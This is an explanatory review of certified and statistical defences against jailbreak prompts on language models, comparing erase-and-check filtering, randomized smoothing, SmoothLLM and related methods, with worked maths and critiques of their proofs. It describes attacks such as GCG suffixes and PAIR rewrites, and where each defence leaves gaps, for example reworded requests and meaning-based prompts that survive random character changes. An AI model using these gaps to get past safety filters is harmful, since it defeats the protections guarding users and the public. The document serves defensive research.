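- A filter guarantee is about a classifier that screens prompts before the model answers them.
- A voting guarantee is about the majority verdict on many randomly altered copies of a prompt, and covers every attack up to a certain size.
- A conditional guarantee also relies on a vote, but holds only if altering an attack makes it fail as often as assumed.

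### A filter that checks shortened prompts

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a filtering procedure with a guarantee. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The procedure runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these versions must be the original request. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, the procedure blocks the prompt, whichever tokens the attacker added.

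The certified accuracy is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, which can be measured without running an attack. Kumar and colleagues used AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. Llama 2, an open language model instructed to act as the filter, recognised 92% of them. A filter trained from DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, recognised all 120 requests held back for testing. This implies a true rate of at least 97.5% with 95% confidence, but only for similar requests, because the filter was trained on other requests from the same collection.

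The DistilBERT guarantee is deterministic because the filter always classifies the same text the same way. Llama 2's classifications vary between runs, so its 92% figure is a statistical estimate. Without erase-and-check, adding 20 tokens got every harmful test request past the DistilBERT filter.

The guarantee covers only added tokens, so the filter may not recognise a request that an attacker has reworded. The guarantee also does not limit what the model replies to a prompt that the filter lets through.

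The number of checks depends heavily on where the attacker may add tokens. For a received prompt of 30 tokens, of which the attacker added up to six, the procedure needs:

| Where the added tokens may be | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 166 |
| Scattered anywhere | 768,212 |

With scattered tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two added tokens and 28 seconds for up to six.

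Each check also adds a chance of blocking a harmless prompt. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, about 97% of harmless prompts passed the Llama 2 version and 98% passed the DistilBERT version. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks 3% of harmless prompts will block about 30 of them for every harmful prompt it receives.

### Voting on whether a prompt is harmful

A voting guarantee can cover changed words as well as added ones. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) apply randomized smoothing to safety detectors, which label prompts as harmful or safe. They replace random tokens in many copies of a prompt and measure the share of copies that the detector flags. They then calculate how low that share could fall if an attacker changed *d* tokens.

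The attacker's changes make some copies less likely and others more likely. In the worst case, the detector flags mainly the copies that become less likely. Suppose 60% of the copies become half as likely and the other 40% become 1.75 times as likely. If the detector flags 80% of all copies, in the worst case it flags all of the first group and half of the second. After the attack, the flagged share is 60 × 0.5 + 20 × 1.75 = 65%. The simpler rule of subtracting the largest possible shift, here 30 points, would guarantee only 50%. Chen and colleagues solve the general version as a knapsack problem, a standard problem about filling a limited space with items of the lowest total value.

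Their certificates make no assumption about how an attack works but cover changes to only a few tokens. With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius on AdvBench was 2.02 tokens for changes anywhere in the prompt. With Llama-3-8B, it was 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only an area at the end of the prompt.

Larger radii may not be desirable. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 added tokens can make a harmful request harmless, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. An accurate detector should then classify the prompt as harmless. Erase-and-check's guarantee covers more added tokens partly because the method blocks any prompt that becomes a recognised harmful request when shortened, even if the full prompt is harmless.

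*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends voting to prompts that combine text and an image. Text and image can each be harmless alone but harmful together, as in some hateful memes. Separate certificates for each would not rule out an attack that changes both. In each copy of the prompt, the method replaces random tokens and adds random noise to the image, then it calculates the worst case for an attacker who changes both.

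Certificates for the verdicts of LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier for images and text, covered 3.07 added tokens on average for memes whose image and text were harmful only in combination. When an attacker could change tokens anywhere, the average fell to 0.33. Both averages come from the 100 memes, out of an original 400, for which at least one of the compared methods could certify something. Counting the other 300 as zero would lower the average for added tokens to about 0.8.

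The certificates hold with 99% confidence, based on 10,000 copies of each input, and each input took about 500 seconds on a data-centre GPU. The system labels an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its copies look unsafe, so one copy in 10,000 is enough, rather than a majority. This low threshold makes it hard for an attacker to hide a harmful input, but it also means that a harmless input can easily trigger the filter by chance.

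### Two certificates with gaps in their proofs

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies a model's answers to classification and maths questions, so it doesn't need a judge to decide whether a response is harmful. A language model first removes the less important words from the text. The method then makes 1,000 copies with random words replaced by synonyms, groups the copies by meaning and keeps the largest group for the vote. With ChatGPT-3.5 answering, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for film-review sentiment, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for maths problems. The figures for RanMASK, which hides random words, were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. The abstract also mentions jailbreak defence, but the experiments cover only these three tasks.

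CluCERT's radii nominally hold with 95% confidence, but a more serious limitation is that the proof assumes the copies of the original and altered texts are identical whenever all the words changed by the attacker are among those replaced. This is true when each word is replaced with a mask symbol, but not when it is replaced with a synonym, because the synonym depends on the original word. If an attacker changes "dull" to "brilliant", copies of one text may contain "boring" where copies of the other contain "excellent".

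The calculation also reduces the attacker's possible effect by an estimated factor. Like RanMASK's β, this factor can be too low because an attacker would pick the words that matter most. CluCERT's radii are therefore better read as estimates than as guarantees.

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) make copies of the user's prompt and hide a random part of each, leaving the system's instructions intact. They first fine-tune the model on partly hidden prompts so that it learns to recognise harmful requests from fragments. A vote across the copies then determines whether the model refuses.

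The paper describes its certificate as deterministic, but the certificate is statistical, because it relies on 100,000 random copies and holds with 99.9% confidence. The paper also sets the winning verdict's required lead too low. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides every token the attacker changed. The proof requires a lead of more than 2 − 2ρ, but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ.

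At the recommended setting, each copy keeps 70% of the user's tokens, so it hides a single changed token with probability 0.3. The proof then requires a lead of more than 1.4, which is impossible, so no prompt can have a certificate against even one change. The paper reports an average radius of 14.6 tokens, but even the mistaken formula would allow a radius of at most seven with 100,000 unanimous votes.

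The results against actual attacks don't depend on the proof. The defence lowered the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters to a request, from 84.2% to 1.2% on Llama-3-8B. Its effect on ordinary use is less clear. One table gives 94.1% accuracy on harmless questions at the recommended setting, compared with 96.5% for the undefended model, but another gives 67.9% at the same setting. The paper describes both as results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so at least one figure or description must be wrong.

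### SmoothLLM and the k-character assumption

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and has the model reply to all of them. The judge labels each reply. SmoothLLM then returns a random reply from those with the majority label.

Robey and colleagues calculate the chance that this stops an attack. If each of *N* copies defeats the attack with probability α, the chance that at least half do is

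$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With a vote over 11 altered copies, the defence succeeds with probability 0.99 if α is 0.8 and 0.75 if α is 0.6. If α is 0.4, it succeeds with probability 0.25, which is worse than the 0.4 for a single altered copy.

The formula treats the copies as independent, which is reasonable because SmoothLLM alters each one separately. Its weak point is α, which depends on the attack. Robey and colleagues calculate α by assuming that an attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least *k* characters of the added string change and succeeds otherwise. Under this assumption, α is the probability that at least *k* of the random changes fall within that string.

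Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, the attacker added 100 of them, and SmoothLLM replaces ten characters at random. Ignoring the small chance that a replacement matches the original character, the results are:

| Changes needed to break the attack (*k*) | Chance that one copy breaks it (α) | Chance that 11 copies succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
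| 6 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

SmoothLLM's guarantee goes from nearly certain to nearly worthless between *k* = 4 and *k* = 6, and a defender cannot know *k* for an untried attack. Unlike a certificate, the guarantee assumes that small changes will break the attack.

Many attacks made with GCG are fragile. With more than six copies of the prompt and random character replacements, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from about 51% on Llama 2 and 98% on Vicuna, another open model, to below 1% on both. The assumption of fragility fits less well when an attack works through its meaning, because a persuasive paragraph is often still understandable with a few typos. Against PAIR, an attack that writes such prompts, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

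### A measured failure rate

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-character assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna with prompts from GCG and PAIR. Success rates fell as more characters changed, but did not drop to zero at any threshold. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, they fitted the curve

$$\text{success rate} = 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

which levels off at 1.3%. They therefore replace the old assumption with a weaker one, that an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε once *k* or more characters have changed.

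In their worked example, an organisation accepts ε = 0.05, and the curve gives *k* = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them added by the attacker, and SmoothLLM changes 24. By their formula, a single copy then stops the attack with probability at least 0.93, and ten copies succeed more than 99.9% of the time, above the organisation's target of 95%.

This is more realistic than assuming that attacks always fail, but the 5% is an average over many attack prompts, while the voting formula requires a limit for each prompt. If every attack has a 5% chance of surviving an alteration, voting almost eliminates the risk. If 5% of attacks survive almost any alteration and the rest never do, the defence stops 95% of attacks however many copies it uses. The average is about the same in both cases, but researchers could tell them apart by altering each attack prompt many times and reporting how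 the survival rate varies between prompts.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the defence. The measured rate describes existing attacks on two seven-billion-parameter models. An attacker who looked for prompts that survive random changes could raise ε, and the organisation would have to measure it again. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the fitted curves may not carry over to other models and attacks.

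### Repairing the altered copies

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step to SmoothLLM. The method disrupts characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then corrects the copy's spelling, paraphrases it, translates it or summarises it, so that the model receives normal text. The judge then decides whether each reply is a refusal. If most copies get an answer, the user receives the model's reply to the unaltered prompt. Otherwise, the user receives a refusal.

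Their theorem guarantees that the vote stops an attack with probability at least 1 − ε if the chance α that the model refuses a single copy satisfies

$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{2N}}$$

To guarantee 95% success with ten copies, the theorem requires α to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but the exact voting formula requires only about 0.70. For the version with two copies, which needs less computation, the theorem requires α to be above 1, so it cannot guarantee 95% success.

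The theorem does not show that any real attack meets the condition. Lin and colleagues argue that enough disruption will raise α sufficiently, because the refusal rate grows at least in proportion to the share of the prompt that changes. They base this on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a quantity can change but doesn't ensure that it rises. In their experiments, 20% of PAIR attacks on Vicuna still succeeded, so the condition probably failed for many of those prompts. The guarantee in the paper's title therefore depends on single copies already being refused often enough.

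### What harmless requests lose

A certified classifier that loses accuracy gives more wrong labels, while a defended chatbot may refuse harmless requests or answer them badly. SmoothLLM mostly worsens the answers, because the user gets a reply to an altered prompt. With 5% of characters changed, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna.

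Disrupting a prompt does the most harm when its instructions are precise. One of Lin and colleagues' test prompts asked for a letter written entirely in lower case. Vicuna used normal capitalization when given a disrupted copy of the prompt, but followed the instruction when given the repaired copy.

Robey and colleagues suggest a variant of SmoothLLM that returns the reply to the original prompt unless every altered copy produces a jailbreak. They report that this restores performance on harmless instructions and keeps similar robustness. But as described, the variant would fail against the attacks SmoothLLM is meant to stop, because the user would receive a harmful reply if the original prompt produces one and its altered copies do not. The published description may therefore leave out a step.

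Lin and colleagues compared several defences on the same models. The table shows the percentage of PAIR attacks that succeeded and the percentage of harmless instructions the model followed correctly. SemanticSmooth paraphrases or otherwise rewrites each copy of the prompt without disrupting it first. The perplexity filter blocks prompts that look unlike normal text. The last two rows cover versions that learn which rewriting operation to use.

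| Defence | PAIR success, Vicuna | Instructions followed, Vicuna | PAIR success, GPT-3.5 | Instructions followed, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 38.1 | 56 | 63.2 |
| Perplexity filter | 96 | 37.7 | 42 | 62.5 |
| Erase-and-check | 6 | 19.3 | 8 | 47.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 52 | 19.8 | 34 | 44.0 |
| SemanticSmooth | 22 | 35.4 | 24 | 58.7 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 20 | 36.7 | 12 | 61.2 |

Erase-and-check stopped the most attacks, although its guarantee does not cover PAIR, which rewrites requests. It also halved Vicuna's score on harmless instructions. The model answers the original prompt whenever the filter lets it through, so the filter probably blocked about half of these instructions. Kumar and colleagues had found that 97% or 98% of harmless prompts passed, but they had ChatGPT write those prompts and trained their DistilBERT filter on similar ones. A filter's false-alarm rate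 on one set of harmless prompts may be a poor predictor of its rate on another.

Disrupt-and-Rectify lost only 1.4 and 2.0 points on harmless instructions. Its policy for choosing repairs was rewarded during training for both blocked attacks and useful answers, and the comparison comes from its developers, so it may do less well on unfamiliar prompts. SemanticSmooth, which has no certificate, also beat SmoothLLM on both measures. In these tests, therefore, a formal guarantee did not indicate better protection or a better balance between protection and usefulness.

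Computing time also varies. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a single run took 0.7 seconds, while Disrupt-and-Rectify took 1.6 seconds with two copies and 7.7 with ten. Screening a prompt with a small filter can be much faster than generating several full replies. The DistilBERT version of erase-and-check needed about 0.3 seconds to cover one added block of up to 30 tokens. Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster version that checks only a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It took less than 0.03 seconds and caught more than 90% of the GCG attacks on the filter, but it has no certificate.

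None of these comparisons includes the uncertified safeguards that leading laboratories run on their own current models, so they don't show how certified defences compare with those safeguards in daily use. That would require measuring, on the same traffic, the share of ordinary requests each system wrongly refuses and the extra computing it uses per request. PIQA and the instruction-following test measure the quality of answers to clearly harmless prompts. A safety filter is more likely to make mistakes on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about which household chemicals not to mix, so a refusal benchmark should include many of them.
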